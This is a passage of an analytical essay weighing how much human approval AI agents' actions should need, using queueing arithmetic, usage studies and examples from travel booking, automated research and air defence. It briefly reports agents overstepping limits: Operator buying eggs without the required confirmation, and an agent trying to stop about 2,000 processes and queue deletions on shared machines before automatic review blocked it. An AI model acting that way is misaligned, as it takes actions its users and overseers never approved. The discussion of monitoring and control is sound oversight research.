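CASEL halved the rate of serious harm compared with verifying every action, and used half the computation. The gain came from using stronger checks on the actions that needed them, not from checking less. CASEL could use sandboxes and human approval, while the "verify every action" rule had only an automatic check that left 42% of failures in place. When Zhang and colleagues restricted CASEL to the same automatic check, its rate of serious harm rose to 15.5%, the same as for verifying every action.

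The simulation did not include a rule requiring human approval of every action. Under its assumptions, that rule would have been the safest, because approval removes 96% of failures wherever it applies. Zhang and colleagues assumed that figure rather than measuring it, and kept it constant however many requests the person had already answered. CASEL requests approval for fewer than two of the 20 actions in a task. The simulation therefore cannot show whether someone who had to approve all 20 would still catch 96% of the failures, which is the most important question for strict approval.

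### Asking only before a commitment

*The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler design that doesn't estimate risk. Its browser agent reads, clicks and types freely but stops before a commitment, such as sending a message, paying, posting or deleting. Ordinary software detects the commitment from the structure of the page, for instance because a click would submit a form, so the AI model doesn't have to judge whether an action is important.

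The user then sees a card with the recipient, the amount and the destination. The software reads these from the form the browser is about to submit, and ignores the agent's description and the button's label. If the recipient or the amount changes between approval and submission, the software cancels the action and asks again. This deals with the kind of mismatch Zhou and colleagues saw in agents' logs, at least for payments and messages. The card would also have to show dates for the user to catch the July 9 booking.

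On legitimate tasks the design produced 0.94 requests per task. The agent completed 78% of them, compared with 80% when it never had to ask, so the requests barely affected its success. That is a very light burden, but the tasks were short, such as submitting a contact form or making a $20 payment, and most contained a single commitment, while the Lisbon trip had ten. Irshad and colleagues also replaced the user with a program that always acted on the warnings it received, so their result doesn't show how long people take over requests or how carefully they read them.

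### What OpenAI's consumer agents ask about

OpenAI has followed a similar principle since its browser agent Operator. The *Operator system card* says the company based that agent's confirmation rules on how severe the possible harm is and how easily it can be reversed. Sherwood News reported that in one OpenAI test of 100 tasks, Operator made a consequential mistake 13% of the time, such as emailing the wrong person or setting the wrong date for a medication reminder. OpenAI said its safeguards cut the rate by about 90%.

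Operator had stricter rules for some tasks. According to a February 2025 NZ Herald article, it stopped working on highly sensitive sites such as banks unless the user actively watched the browser window, and it was supposed to decline job applications. The article also describes how Operator bought eggs without asking for the required confirmation. OpenAI replied that the agent had made a mistake and that the company was examining why it "occasionally doesn't send confirmations".

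The egg purchase shows a weakness of letting the agent decide when to ask. If an outside system controls the action, an agent that fails to ask cannot complete the purchase. ChatGPT Wallet is closer to this arrangement. The payment token comes only after the user approves and, as Constantin reports, the agent never sees the real card details, so it could not pay through the wallet without approval.

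OpenAI's current agents, Dots, also work without instructions, which makes the distinction between reading and acting more important. Reynar (2026) reports in *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* that they use read-only tools to read the user's connected apps in the background. One early tester's dot noticed that he had forgotten to invoice a publication, prepared the invoice, and sent it once he approved. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices that a recently bought television now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request after the user agrees.

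Users can change which actions need their approval. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* says users choose what the dot can do on its own and can pause it at any time. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also describes user-written "Custom Rules" and a separate check before a dot acts. But *Your Agent's Approve Button Is Training Users to Stop Reading* (2026), an essay by the design consultancy AI Guild Blue, says users have to change passwords themselves, whatever their preferences.

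### Errands under a stricter rule

The invoice and refund tasks would both remain practical under strict approval if the agent didn't need permission to read information or write private drafts. Each task has essentially one outward action, and a delay of a few hours rarely matters, provided the refund request arrives before the price-match period ends. The user also benefits before approving anything, because the agent has already found the forgotten invoice or the lower price.

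Watching for an apartment, another of OpenAI's examples, depends almost entirely on the exemption for reading. An agent that checks five listing websites once an hour loads at least 120 pages a day. If each load needed approval, it would be easier for the user to check the websites without the agent. With reading exempt, the agent can watch all day and ask only before it contacts a landlord, although a popular apartment may be taken before the user answers.

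Rearranging volunteers' shifts is harder because it takes several messages, and each may depend on the last reply. If the agent has to try six people in turn, and each approval takes 10 seconds plus 30 seconds lost to the interruption, the organiser spends four minutes on approvals. Writing six short messages without the agent might take ten minutes, so the agent still helps, but not by much. Approving one message and a list of six names together would take less than a minute. This works because the messages are nearly identical and the organiser can foresee them, which is seldom true of the edits in a long coding task.

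For office changes that are important but reversible, AI Guild Blue recommends letting the agent act and then list the changes in a digest that the user reads when they choose. This would spare the user many interruptions, though the essay offers no measurements. It works only if nobody relies on a change before the user reviews it. An agent can restore a deleted calendar event in seconds, but that doesn't help if the meeting has already taken place by the time the user reads the digest.

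Purchases may also stop needing individual approval. Constantin reports that OpenAI expects users eventually to let their agents make purchases without asking, within limits on spending, categories or time periods. The earlier arithmetic gives a rough spending limit. If the agent gets 1% of purchases wrong, a wrong purchase is a total loss, and the user's time is worth €30 an hour, a 10-second approval costs more than it saves on anything under about €8. If the request also interrupts other work and takes another 30 seconds, the threshold rises to about €33, which is still far below the price of the Lisbon hotel.

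## One person supervising many agents

A person with several errands or programming tasks can start an agent for each, but must then divide their attention among the agents. Suppose a travel agency employee runs ten agents and approves every action. Each agent books a different trip, which takes 200 actions. As in the Lisbon example, an action takes six seconds and a review takes ten.

With a single agent, the employee approves one action every 16 seconds. With ten agents, a request is always waiting, so the employee approves one every ten seconds, which is the fastest they can go. If the agents take turns, each gets an answer every 100 seconds. In that time, an agent works for six seconds, spends ten under review and waits for the other 84. The queue delays the agents just as an absent approver would, even though the employee never leaves the screen.

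The ten trips take about five and a half hours this way, compared with nearly nine hours if the employee runs the agents one after another. Ten agents are only 1.6 times as fast as one. Without approvals, all ten would finish in 20 minutes.

### The fan-out formula

The figure of 1.6 follows from a formula that Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich developed in research on how people control robots. They called the number of robots one person can keep working the *fan-out*:

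fan-out = (work time + attention time) / attention time

Work time is how long a robot or agent works between requests, and attention time is how long the person spends on each request. If an agent works for four minutes and then needs one minute of attention, the person can attend to four other agents while the first one works, so the fan-out is five. If it works for six seconds and needs ten seconds of attention, the fan-out is 1.6, and even a second agent spends part of its time waiting.

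By the same formula, one person can keep ten agents busy only if each agent works between requests for at least nine times as long as a review takes. That is 90 seconds for a ten-second review and nine minutes for a one-minute review. With a thousand agents, each would have to work for almost 2.8 hours between ten-second reviews. A company could hire more approvers instead, but if each agent worked for six seconds between ten-second reviews, it would need seven approvers to keep ten agents running at full speed.

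Attention time includes the time lost switching between agents' tasks. The table shows the formula's results for the four approval rules for the Lisbon trip, first without switching time and then with 30 seconds of it per request.

| What needs approval | Work between requests | Review of each request | Fan-out | Fan-out with 30 s lost per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action, page loads included | 6 s | 10 s | 1.6 | 1.2 |
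| Every action except page loads | 24 s | 10 s | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| Payments, reservations and messages | 2 min | 10 s | 13 | 4 |
| One plan for the whole job | 20 min | 10 min | 3 | 2.9 |

Plan approval was the best rule for a traveller who had one agent and kept leaving the screen. It is less attractive for someone with many agents, because reading a full plan takes longer than answering ten short requests.

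In OpenAI's April snapshot, coding agents under manual approval asked for approval about once every 14 actions. At six seconds per action, an agent would work for about 84 seconds between requests. One person could then supervise nine agents if each review took ten seconds, but only three if switching to each request took another 30 seconds.

These figures are upper limits because requests don't arrive at even intervals. Sometimes three agents need an answer at once, and at other times none does. With a fan-out of five, suppose the work and attention times vary randomly around their averages of four minutes and one minute. By a standard queueing calculation (which assumes exponentially distributed times), each request waits about 75 seconds on average, even though the person is idle about 20% of the time.

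The formula also treats attention time as fixed. A supervisor with five agents has to remember which project a request belongs to and what the agent was trying to do, so each decision may take longer than it would with one agent. Or the supervisor may read less carefully. Spending two seconds on each request instead of ten raises the fan-out from 1.6 to 4, but makes the supervisor much less likely to notice a wrong date or a dangerous command.

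### How many agents people run at once

Most people who use Codex outside OpenAI are not yet near these limits. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest number of Codex agents each user ran at once in the week before 11 June 2026, counting agents as simultaneous if their turns overlapped for more than 30 seconds. About 67% of users with organisational accounts and 64% with individual accounts never ran two at once, and most of the others never ran more than two.

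Among OpenAI's own staff, by contrast, only 10.7% never ran more than one agent at a time during the week, and 28.6% ran five or more at once at some point. These figures are based on each person's weekly peak, so someone who ran five agents at once for a minute counts the same as someone who did so all week.

Total running time is a better measure of sustained use. The median OpenAI employee had agents running for 2.5 hours on 11 June. At the 99th percentile, the total was about 71 hours a day, equivalent to three agents working around the clock. If those 71 hours consisted of six-second actions, approving them all at ten seconds each would take 118 hours. Approving one action in 14 would still take eight and a half hours, a full working day.

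People are also giving agents larger tasks. Johnston and colleagues had an AI model estimate how long each request would take an experienced person working without AI. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the share of individual users who made at least one request estimated at more than eight hours rose from 2.1% to 25.6%. The share with at least one request estimated at more than an hour rose from 35.4% to 70.2%. A longer task gives the user more reason to start another agent while waiting, and when every action needs approval, it also leads to more approval requests.

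People probably became more ambitious in what they asked for, though some of this growth could come from their sending more requests, since each one is another chance to cross the eight-hour line. If all users were alike and the mix of requests had stayed the same, they would have needed to send about 14 times as many to produce the whole increase. The measure covers only what people asked for, and an agent may have failed at the task or left it half done.

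There are reasons to treat the figures with caution. The authors work for OpenAI or were paid by it as contractors, and the company sells the product they studied. The underlying data are private, so outsiders can't repeat the analysis. The task estimates come from a random 0.1% of individual accounts, limited to people who let OpenAI train on their data, and the records for February and March are incomplete. OpenAI asks readers in its summary of the study, *How agents are transforming work* (2026), to treat the estimates as directional rather than exact. The concurrency counts are simpler and probably more reliable. But OpenAI's employees can use its models without limit and are trained in Codex, so their habits may not spread to ordinary companies.

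The study also can't show how much time the agents spent waiting for people. Its running times include pauses of up to 30 minutes but leave out longer ones, which often happen because an agent needs input. An agent that waited 20 minutes for permission could be counted as running, while one that waited an hour would seem switched off. The counts of running agents also don't show which approval settings people chose. OpenAI's staff may run many agents because automatic review has removed most approval requests, or the company may have adopted automatic review because they already ran so many.

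### Waiting agents at Anthropic

In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that by August 2026 interactive agents, the kind employees direct themselves, worked six hours for every hour employees worked. They conclude that human attention now limits what agents can produce. Their evidence includes usage logs, output data, staff surveys, calendars and 17 in-depth interviews, according to *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

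Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in Fortune that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person's input. The article's title, *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, quotes an Anthropic employee's description of the job.

The elapsed time behind the 80% idle figure may include nights, lunches and meetings. If an agent worked for 4.8 hours of an eight-hour day and its session stayed open until the next morning, it would be busy for 60% of the working day but idle for 80% of the full 24 hours. Waiting during working hours could therefore be half as common as the figure suggests. If the figure excludes such breaks, the bottleneck is severe. A person with a fan-out of five who never took a break would have to supervise 20 agents for each to be idle 80% of the time.

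The objection matters less for tasks with a close deadline, because a night spent waiting for approval uses up the time available whether or not anyone counts it as idle.

Waiting for input also includes more than waiting for approval. An agent may have finished its task and need a new one, or it may have asked what the user meant. Strict approval would add to the time agents spend waiting for input, but some of that time would remain even with no approval at all.

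An agent can also spend little of its time working when no person is involved. Blahunka (2026), in *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, timed a night in which one Claude Code session managed the others and approved their plans. The sessions built 11 features for a phone app in 14.6 hours, one feature at a time, and the model was working for only 26% of that time. Running tests and building the app took up much of the rest. Such delays slow an agent down, but they also lengthen the time between its requests, so one person can supervise more such agents.

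*Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026), a software engineer's commentary, notes that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. The criticism is fair, because an idle agent draws no salary and a company can start another one cheaply. Idle time matters when it delays something valuable or when the person supervising has no attention left, and the 80% figure alone is not enough to establish either.

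Employees' efforts to manage their agents are better evidence that attention is scarce. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the share of their interactive Claude sessions devoted to managing agents rose from 10% to 22%. Wilmers and colleagues call this "meta-work", which includes monitoring agents' progress and building tools that show what agents are doing. Hochstein also mentions an agent that sorts other agents' requests and one that reviews another agent's output. Infrastructure teams had the highest share of meta-work, at 29%.

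Sorting requests by urgency is useful because agents judge urgency poorly. One engineer in the study compared them to children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as they would for a bleeding finger. But sorting alone doesn't reduce the number of decisions the person has to make. That number falls only if the sorting agent can also approve some requests itself.

Some employees already can't read everything their agents write. Hochstein gives the study's estimates of how many hours a person would need to read a week's output from their own agents at 250 words a minute: 12 in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research, which is more than the 168 hours in a week. These figures overstate the time approval takes, because approving an action doesn't require reading everything the agent has written. But they do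 suggest that an engineer who approves a command has usually read very little of the work that led to it.

### Which agent to answer first

When several agents are waiting, the order in which the person answers them affects the total delay. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) model this problem mathematically in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*. Each agent has a task and lacks one piece of information, such as the latest delivery date a manager would accept for a purchase. In each period, the agent can search old records for the answer or do work that doesn't depend on it. It can also send the person a question and carry on while it waits. The person is available only in some periods and answers at most one question in each.

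The aim is to minimise the total penalty from four sources. Every unfinished task adds a delay penalty in each period, and urgent tasks add more. The other three penalties are for the computing each search uses, the interruption each question causes, and the time the person spends on each answer.

Wang and colleagues prove that no scoring rule is always optimal if it scores each waiting question by its own urgency and the agent's chance of finding the answer alone, and the person answers the highest score first. In their small example, task A incurs a penalty of 4 per period of delay, and a search would find its answer with probability 0.75. For task B, the penalty is 1 per period and the probability is 0.1. For task C, the penalty is 0.5 per period, and only the person can answer its question. The person is always available. A search adds a penalty of 0.01, and asking and answering together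 add 0.10.

| Who gets the first answer | Total expected cost with A and B | Total expected cost with A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6.100 | 7.650 |
| B | 6.135 | 7.360 |
| C | – | 7.860 |

With only A and B, the first period of delay costs 5 whichever agent the person answers first. If the person answers A while B searches, the answer and the search add 0.11. B's search fails nine times in ten, and B then needs another period and an answer, which cost 1.10. The total is 5 + 0.11 + 0.9 × 1.10 = 6.10. If the person answers B while A searches, A's search fails one time in four, but each failure costs 4.10, so the total is slightly higher at 6.135.

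Adding task C reverses the order in which the person should answer A and B. If the person answers A first, B will probably still need an answer in the second period, and C has to wait until the third. If the person answers B first, A will probably be resolved without the person's help, which leaves the person free to answer C in the second period. A and B are the same in both groups, so a score based on each task alone would rank them the same way in both and be wrong in one.

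Finding the exact best order becomes too slow as the number of agents grows. Wang and colleagues therefore solve the problem for each task alone and for each pair of tasks. The difference is the extra penalty that comes from two tasks sharing one person. If both tasks need an answer and have no other work to do, this extra penalty is the delay penalty of the less urgent task divided by the chance that the person is available in a given period. With delay penalties of 4 and 1 and a person available half the time, it is 2. Adding the penalties for the single tasks and the extra penalties for all the pairs gives an estimate for the whole group, and the method picks the next step with the lowest estimate.

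Across 864 simulated groups of three or four tasks, the method came within 0.07% of the lowest possible cost on average. It cost 18% less than always asking the most urgent question first, 29% less than searching once before asking, and 31% less than asking in random order.

Most of that reduction comes from knowing when a search is worthwhile, not from coordinating the agents. The reduction was only 1.1% compared with a method that makes good decisions for each agent but ignores the others. Coordination matters more in large groups. In a separate set of simulations, the reduction compared with the same method rose from 2.3% with four tasks to 12.1% with 48.

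Wang and colleagues also tested real AI agents on groups of four purchasing tasks, with a script in place of the person. Coordination cut costs by 11% when the person was rarely available and searching was expensive, and by 2.5% or less in the other three settings. The 11% is an average over only ten groups, and their results varied widely, but the model predicts a similar saving of about 9%.

### Questions and permissions

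The model covers questions, but requests for permission put the approver in a worse position. An agent that finds the delivery date in an old order no longer needs to ask for it, whereas under strict approval an agent cannot grant its own permission however long it searches. Letting agents resolve more for themselves, the model's most efficient way to save the person's attention, is therefore unavailable.

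Requests for permission, however, may be easier to prioritize. Wang and colleagues show that answering the most urgent task first is optimal when no search can succeed and the agents have nothing else to do. The reversal in the example depended on A's chance of finding its own answer. An approver whose agents are all stuck could therefore simply rank requests by urgency, provided that something more reliable than the agents' own requests determines urgency.

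This result applies to tasks with one request each, but an agent booking a trip under strict approval makes 200. Each approval lets the agent work for six seconds before it has to queue again. In the model, every decision is also correct and takes the same time, so the result leaves out the chance that a tired approver allows a bad action.

One of its findings does partly apply here. An agent with other work left should often ask early, because the answer may arrive while it is still busy. An agent planning a trip could request permission to email the hotel while it continues to compare flights, which needs no approval if reading is exempt. This reduces the time each agent spends waiting. But a person who needs ten seconds per request still can't approve more than six a minute, however early the requests arrive.

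## Research by trial and error

In exploratory research, most attempts fail and nobody can tell beforehand which ones will succeed, whereas nearly every action in booking a trip brings the booking closer. Such research works because each attempt takes few enough resources that many can be made. Even a short wait before each attempt can severely reduce that number, as the fewer-attempts formula showed.

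### Why nobody can approve the plan in advance

Andrej Karpathy's AutoResearch, a 630-line program, is a simple example of such a search. An AI model edits the script that trains another model, runs the training for five minutes, keeps the change if a test score improves, and tries something else. In *AutoResearch at Production Scale*, Chandran, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe adapting it for Amazon's book recommendations, where a single attempt can take most of a day.

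In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026), one agent ran about 100 experiments in sequence over ten weeks to improve an image-recognition model. In the earlier phases, between 32% and 38% of its ideas improved the model, but only 12% did in the last phase. Each experiment changed one thing in the best design so far, so every success changed the design that the next experiment started from. Some lessons also reversed. For example, blending training images together hurt accuracy on a small dataset but helped on a larger one.

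A plan for this kind of search would have to cover every possible series of results. If each experiment can succeed or fail, and the agent would do something different in each case, a plan for ten experiments needs 1,023 entries, and the agent will use only ten of them.

Someone could still approve a set amount of work, such as ten experiments on one computer before morning. This still counts as strict approval if software enforces the limits, but the approver no longer knows what the experiments will be. Even an approver who reads each proposal can check that the experiment is safe and within the limits, but usually has to let it run to find out whether it works. *AIM* (2026), a paper on how agents should choose research ideas, notes that most of the resources go into testing ideas rather than proposing them.

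Having fewer attempts matters less if the gains come early. In Safdar and Saadeldin's study, the first 13 experiments produced about 90% of the total improvement on the first dataset, and the next 54 produced the rest. At Amazon, by contrast, nearly half the improvement in the slower of two systems came late in the last of six runs. A search for a proof may produce nothing of value until the final step.

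### Experiments that run overnight

Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, uses agents for this kind of search. An agent studies cases that the driving software missed, proposes a change, runs experiments and keeps adjusting. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that the Nuro engineer Kai Zhou started an agent at 10 p.m. and it worked until 5 a.m. In the morning he had three pull requests, which are proposed code changes waiting for someone to accept them.

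Zhou had earlier built an approval system in which a small model let the routine 90% of actions through and sent the rest to a person. An overnight run would soon have reached one of the remaining actions and stopped until someone woke up.

"Only auto mode enables this kind of workload," Zhou told Vorwerck, referring to the Claude Code mode in which a second model reviews the agent's actions. Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the article that quotes Zhou. The claim is too broad, because a fixed rule can also approve an experiment at 3 a.m., when a person may be asleep. People still decide whether to merge the pull requests, and by then they have test results that nobody had when the agent proposed the experiments.

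The harm from waiting depends on how long each attempt takes. Kavalsky, Hegde and colleagues (2022) studied simulations of catalysts in *By how much can closed-loop frameworks accelerate computational materials discovery?* These simulations finish at unpredictable hours and often need a researcher to restart them or fix an error. The team simulated a million jobs with a researcher who checked during working hours, occasionally outside them, and not at night. They estimated the resulting delay at nine hours, while each of the other manual tasks took between 2 and 16 minutes.

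The table shows what share of the attempts would remain if each one had to wait 15 minutes or nine hours for approval.

| Search | Length of one attempt | Attempts left with a 15-minute wait | Attempts left with a nine-hour wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karpathy's experiments | 5 minutes | 25% | 1% |
| Safdar and Saadeldin's median run | 2.5 hours | 91% | 22% |
| Amazon's slower system | about 14 hours | 98% | 61% |

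*Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) analyses 10,000 experiments that agents proposed, each lasting about 3 to 10 minutes. If each approval took 10 seconds of review and the interruption took another 30 seconds of the reviewer's time, approving them all would take 111 hours, or nearly three working weeks. A company could pay for that labour more easily than it could avoid delays, which would require someone to be available every few minutes, day and night.

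Slower searches take much less of an approver's time. The agents in *Deep Researcher Agent* (2026) ran two to four experiments a day on each of four projects for more than a month. One person could approve every experiment in about 5 to 11 minutes a day, although the computers would often sit idle overnight waiting for approval.

Approval is also more worthwhile when each attempt is expensive. In Amazon's slower system, a run took 9 to 19 hours on several processors and cost hundreds of dollars. Runs in the faster system took 6 to 52 minutes and cost about 760 times less. Chandran and colleagues had a second model check and correct the slower system's code before each run. In its first use, the second model fixed 14 faults, one of which would have left seven of eight processors idle for more than ten hours. In the faster system, software reversed changes that failed. Chandran and colleagues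 conclude that checks before a run are worthwhile only when runs are expensive, though they acknowledge that two systems are limited evidence.

As a rough calculation, suppose a slow run costs $760, a fast run costs $1, and a reviewer costs $60 an hour. About 18% of the slow runs failed for technical reasons, and about 35% of the fast runs were unproductive. A reviewer who prevented all this waste could spend up to 137 minutes on each slow run before the review cost more than it saved, but only 21 seconds on each fast run.

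No reviewer would prevent all of the waste, but some of it was easy to spot. The faster system's agent tried a training length that had already failed at least six times, despite a written instruction not to. In another run, 11 experiments in a row failed for the same reason before a person stepped in. Someone who checked the results every few hours could have caught both problems without approving each experiment.

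### Ten thousand agents in a sandbox

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit, was one of six remaining Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. In September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that a smooth flow can break down if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that a group of about 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours. Writing it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, took another 17 hours.

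To estimate what strict approval would have required, we can assume that all 10,000 agents worked for the full 88 hours, each agent took one action a minute, and each review took 10 seconds.

approvals = 10,000 × 88 × 60 = 52.8 million

review time = 52.8 million × 10 seconds ≈ 147,000 hours

One person reviewing the agents' actions for 2,000 hours a year would need 73 years. Keeping up with the agents would take about 1,670 reviewers at any moment, or 5,000 people across three daily shifts. At $30 an hour, the reviewing would cost $4.4 million. OpenAI executives put the cost of solving the problem in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), so approval might have cost about as much as the search. OpenAI could probably have afforded that, but it would have struggled to find 5,000 people able to judge what the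 agents were doing.

OpenAI has not published the number of actions, so one a minute is a guess. The agents produced about 130 billion tokens (words or parts of words) while solving the problem, or roughly 2,500 per agent per minute under these assumptions. That is a plausible amount of reasoning and code for one action. The estimate of total working time is probably too high, because OpenAI moved agents over from other problems during the search.

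A more cautious estimate counts only the 2.7 million messages the agents sent one another, each of which is a side effect. Approving them would take 7,500 hours, or 85 people reviewing around the clock.

Most of these approvals would have prevented no harm. The agents worked in isolation, where they could run code and read a stored copy of the internet, so loading a page could not leak information to an outside server. A mistaken step in a proof wastes computing time, and the Lean check catches any mistake that reaches the final version.

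Requiring approval only at the edge of the sandbox takes far less time. People had to decide to start the search, pay for it and publish the result, and they also changed its direction. After nearly 100 agents had solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours, OpenAI moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. It later switched them to a newer version of the model and passed the most useful ideas between groups. Even if 20 people had each spent an eight-hour day on these decisions, the total would be 160 hours, about a thousandth of the time needed to approve every action.

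This arrangement depends on the agents staying inside the sandbox. An approver at its boundary sees very little of what happens inside, so detecting agents that cooperate on something harmful requires monitoring. OpenAI says it monitored these agents throughout.

### A laboratory that works in rounds

In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. They wanted to make proteins more cheaply in a mixture of cell contents rather than in living cells. GPT-5 designed the mixtures, robots prepared and measured them, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next round.

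Six rounds of testing over six months cut the cost of a test protein by 40%, from the best published result of $698 per gram to $422. The rounds covered 29,527 mixtures on 480 plates, each with 384 small wells. Additional tests brought the totals to about 36,000 mixtures and more than 580 plates.

GPT-5 designed many plates in each round before it saw any of that round's results, so a person could have approved them together. Reviewing every mixture for 10 seconds would take 82 hours, and reviewing every plate for five minutes would take 40 hours. Spending a full working day on each round would take 48 hours, and even if that delayed each round by a day, the project would take only six days longer.

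Software already checked every plate for problems such as impossible volumes or missing controls, but two of the 480 plates still had serious design errors. One exceeded the permitted volume, and the other contained only glucose and ribose because of a unit conversion mistake. Spending forty hours on review to catch two bad plates would not be worthwhile if the only risk were wasted materials, but it could be in a laboratory that handled dangerous substances.

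People also controlled what entered the laboratory. They wrote the robots' instructions, prepared and loaded the ingredients, and decided which of GPT-5's suggested new ingredients to buy. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) lists the need for human oversight of ingredients and protocol improvements among the project's limitations. This oversight is an advantage when actions need approval, because people were already involved in buying and handling materials.

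Working in rounds need not make a search much less efficient. Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2015), in *Batched bandit problems*, analysed clinical trials that compare two treatments, where researchers see results only at the end of each batch of patients. They measured *regret*, the total benefit that patients lose compared with giving everyone the better treatment. With T patients and M batches, their policy keeps the worst-case regret to roughly

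T^(1 / (2 − 2^(1 − M)))

The table gives the values for 10,000 patients. They leave out constant and logarithmic factors, so only the comparison between rows matters.

| Batches | Approximate worst-case regret |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 464 |
| 3 | 193 |
| 4 | 136 |
| 6 | 108 |
| Results after every patient | 100 |

Running all the trials in a single batch is like approving a plan once and never revising it, because no result arrives in time to change it. Splitting them into six batches works almost as well as seeing each result immediately.

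The result applies to a choice between two fixed treatments, each tested many times. Choosing among thousands of mixtures is harder, but a round can still test many at once. The theory gives little guidance for a search in which each attempt builds on the last. Safdar and Saadeldin ran one experiment at a time so that their agent could tell which change caused which result. Approving ten experiments at once would have meant giving up that knowledge.

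### Shared computers, money and materials

Proof search and simulation can run almost entirely in a sandbox, so requiring approval only for actions that reach outside it causes little delay. Approval delays an experiment most when each attempt uses something that other people need or that can't be recovered. Many machine-learning experiments fall between these cases because their code may run in isolation but uses shared computing time. Nuro says in a job advert that its research loop runs on the systems that train its driving model, with "real compute budgets".

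On shared computers, an agent can also damage other people's work. In one incident at Anthropic, an agent tried to stop processes across about 2,000 units of running software. It had also queued deletions that would have shut down hundreds of processors that were training other models. Claude Code's automatic review blocked the commands.

A company can avoid most of these approvals by giving the agent its own computers and a spending limit. The agent can then run as many experiments as the limit allows, and needs approval only to exceed it or to use or change anything else. This works less well for experiments that use physical materials. A laboratory can limit how much an agent uses, but someone still has to restock the supplies, and a spoiled sample may be irreplaceable.

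### Work that nobody would otherwise have done

Approval can also stop people from starting exploratory work. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 about how they used Claude. Respondents estimated that 27% of their work with Claude would not have been done otherwise. Their examples included data dashboards, documentation, testing, and exploratory work that would not have been worth doing by hand.

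The 27% figure is a self-reported estimate from employees of Anthropic, which makes Claude, and their answers were not anonymous. Anthropic does not say how much of this work was exploratory. But any work of this kind is sensitive to added effort, because the employee had already judged it not worth doing without AI. It goes ahead only if it is worth the time needed to instruct the agent, approve its actions and check the result.

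In Anthropic's usage records for August 2025, the longest unbroken run of actions in a Claude Code session averaged 21.2, and the average session had 4.1 human turns. A typical session therefore had roughly 21 to 87 actions. If every action needed a 10-second review, approval would take 3.5 to 14.5 minutes per session. If each interruption took another 30 seconds, the total would be 14 to 58 minutes.

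How much of the 27% would still be worth doing depends on how far each task's value exceeds the effort it now takes, which nobody has measured. Suppose, for illustration, that this margin is spread evenly between zero and one hour of the employee's time. If approvals added 3.5 minutes to each task, 94% of the tasks would still be worth doing. About three-quarters would be if approvals added 14.5 minutes, and only 3% if they added 58 minutes. Exempting actions that only read information would reduce the added time, often by half or more.

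Some of this work was probably already done with manual approval, since Claude Code asked for permission by default at the time, although Anthropic does not report how many of its employees had changed the setting. Dashboards and documentation are not usually urgent, so a few minutes spent on approval would be tolerable. One researcher ran many copies of Claude at once to explore different solutions, which would be much harder to sustain with manual approval. If each copy worked for a minute between 10-second reviews, one person could keep seven busy, or only two or three if every interruption took another 30 seconds.

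## Air defence and cyber defence: when there are seconds or minutes to act

In air defence and network defence, an action often stops being useful before anyone can review and approve it. A ship that waits too long for permission to shoot at an incoming missile may sink, whereas an experiment that waits overnight for approval wastes some computing time. Engineers therefore have to decide what the machine should do when nobody answers.

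### Consent and veto

Aviation researchers distinguish *management by consent*, in which the machine proposes an action and carries it out only if a person agrees, from *management by exception*, in which the machine announces an action and carries it out unless a person vetoes it in time. Strict approval by a person is management by consent. The difference matters most when the person doesn't respond, because the machine then acts only under management by exception.

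Suppose the person answers in time with probability p and, having answered, spots a wrong action with probability c. If the person never refuses a correct action, then

consent: correct actions carried out = p, wrong actions carried out = p × (1 − c)

veto: correct actions carried out = 1, wrong actions carried out = 1 − p × c

The table uses c = 0.8.

| Chance of an answer in time | Correct actions, consent | Wrong actions, consent | Correct actions, veto | Wrong actions, veto |
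|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 19% | 100% | 24% |
| 30% | 30% | 6% | 100% | 76% |

Requiring consent and allowing a veto give similar results when there is plenty of time to review an action. When time is short, requiring consent blocks most of the useful actions, while a veto lets through most of the harmful ones.

Time pressure also lowers c. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight descents while answering instructions from air traffic control. Each descent contained a conflict, in which either the instruction set incompatible goals or the aircraft's automation carried it out wrongly. The pilots often missed the conflict and let the automation go ahead, especially under time pressure. They were most likely to miss it when the automation did more than they expected.

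*Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) describes how some flight computers delete the altitude limits stored for the descent when a pilot enters a new landing runway. Pilots tend to check that the change they asked for has happened, so they often don't notice the deletion. Olson also cites research showing that people under time pressure use less of the available information and tend to stick with one strategy. A second crew member catches relatively few of these errors, because both people understand the situation in much the same way.

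Hurried consent can be both slow and unreliable. If haste halves c to 0.4 in the second row of the table, consent still allows only 30% of the correct actions, but the share of wrong actions that get through triples to 18%.

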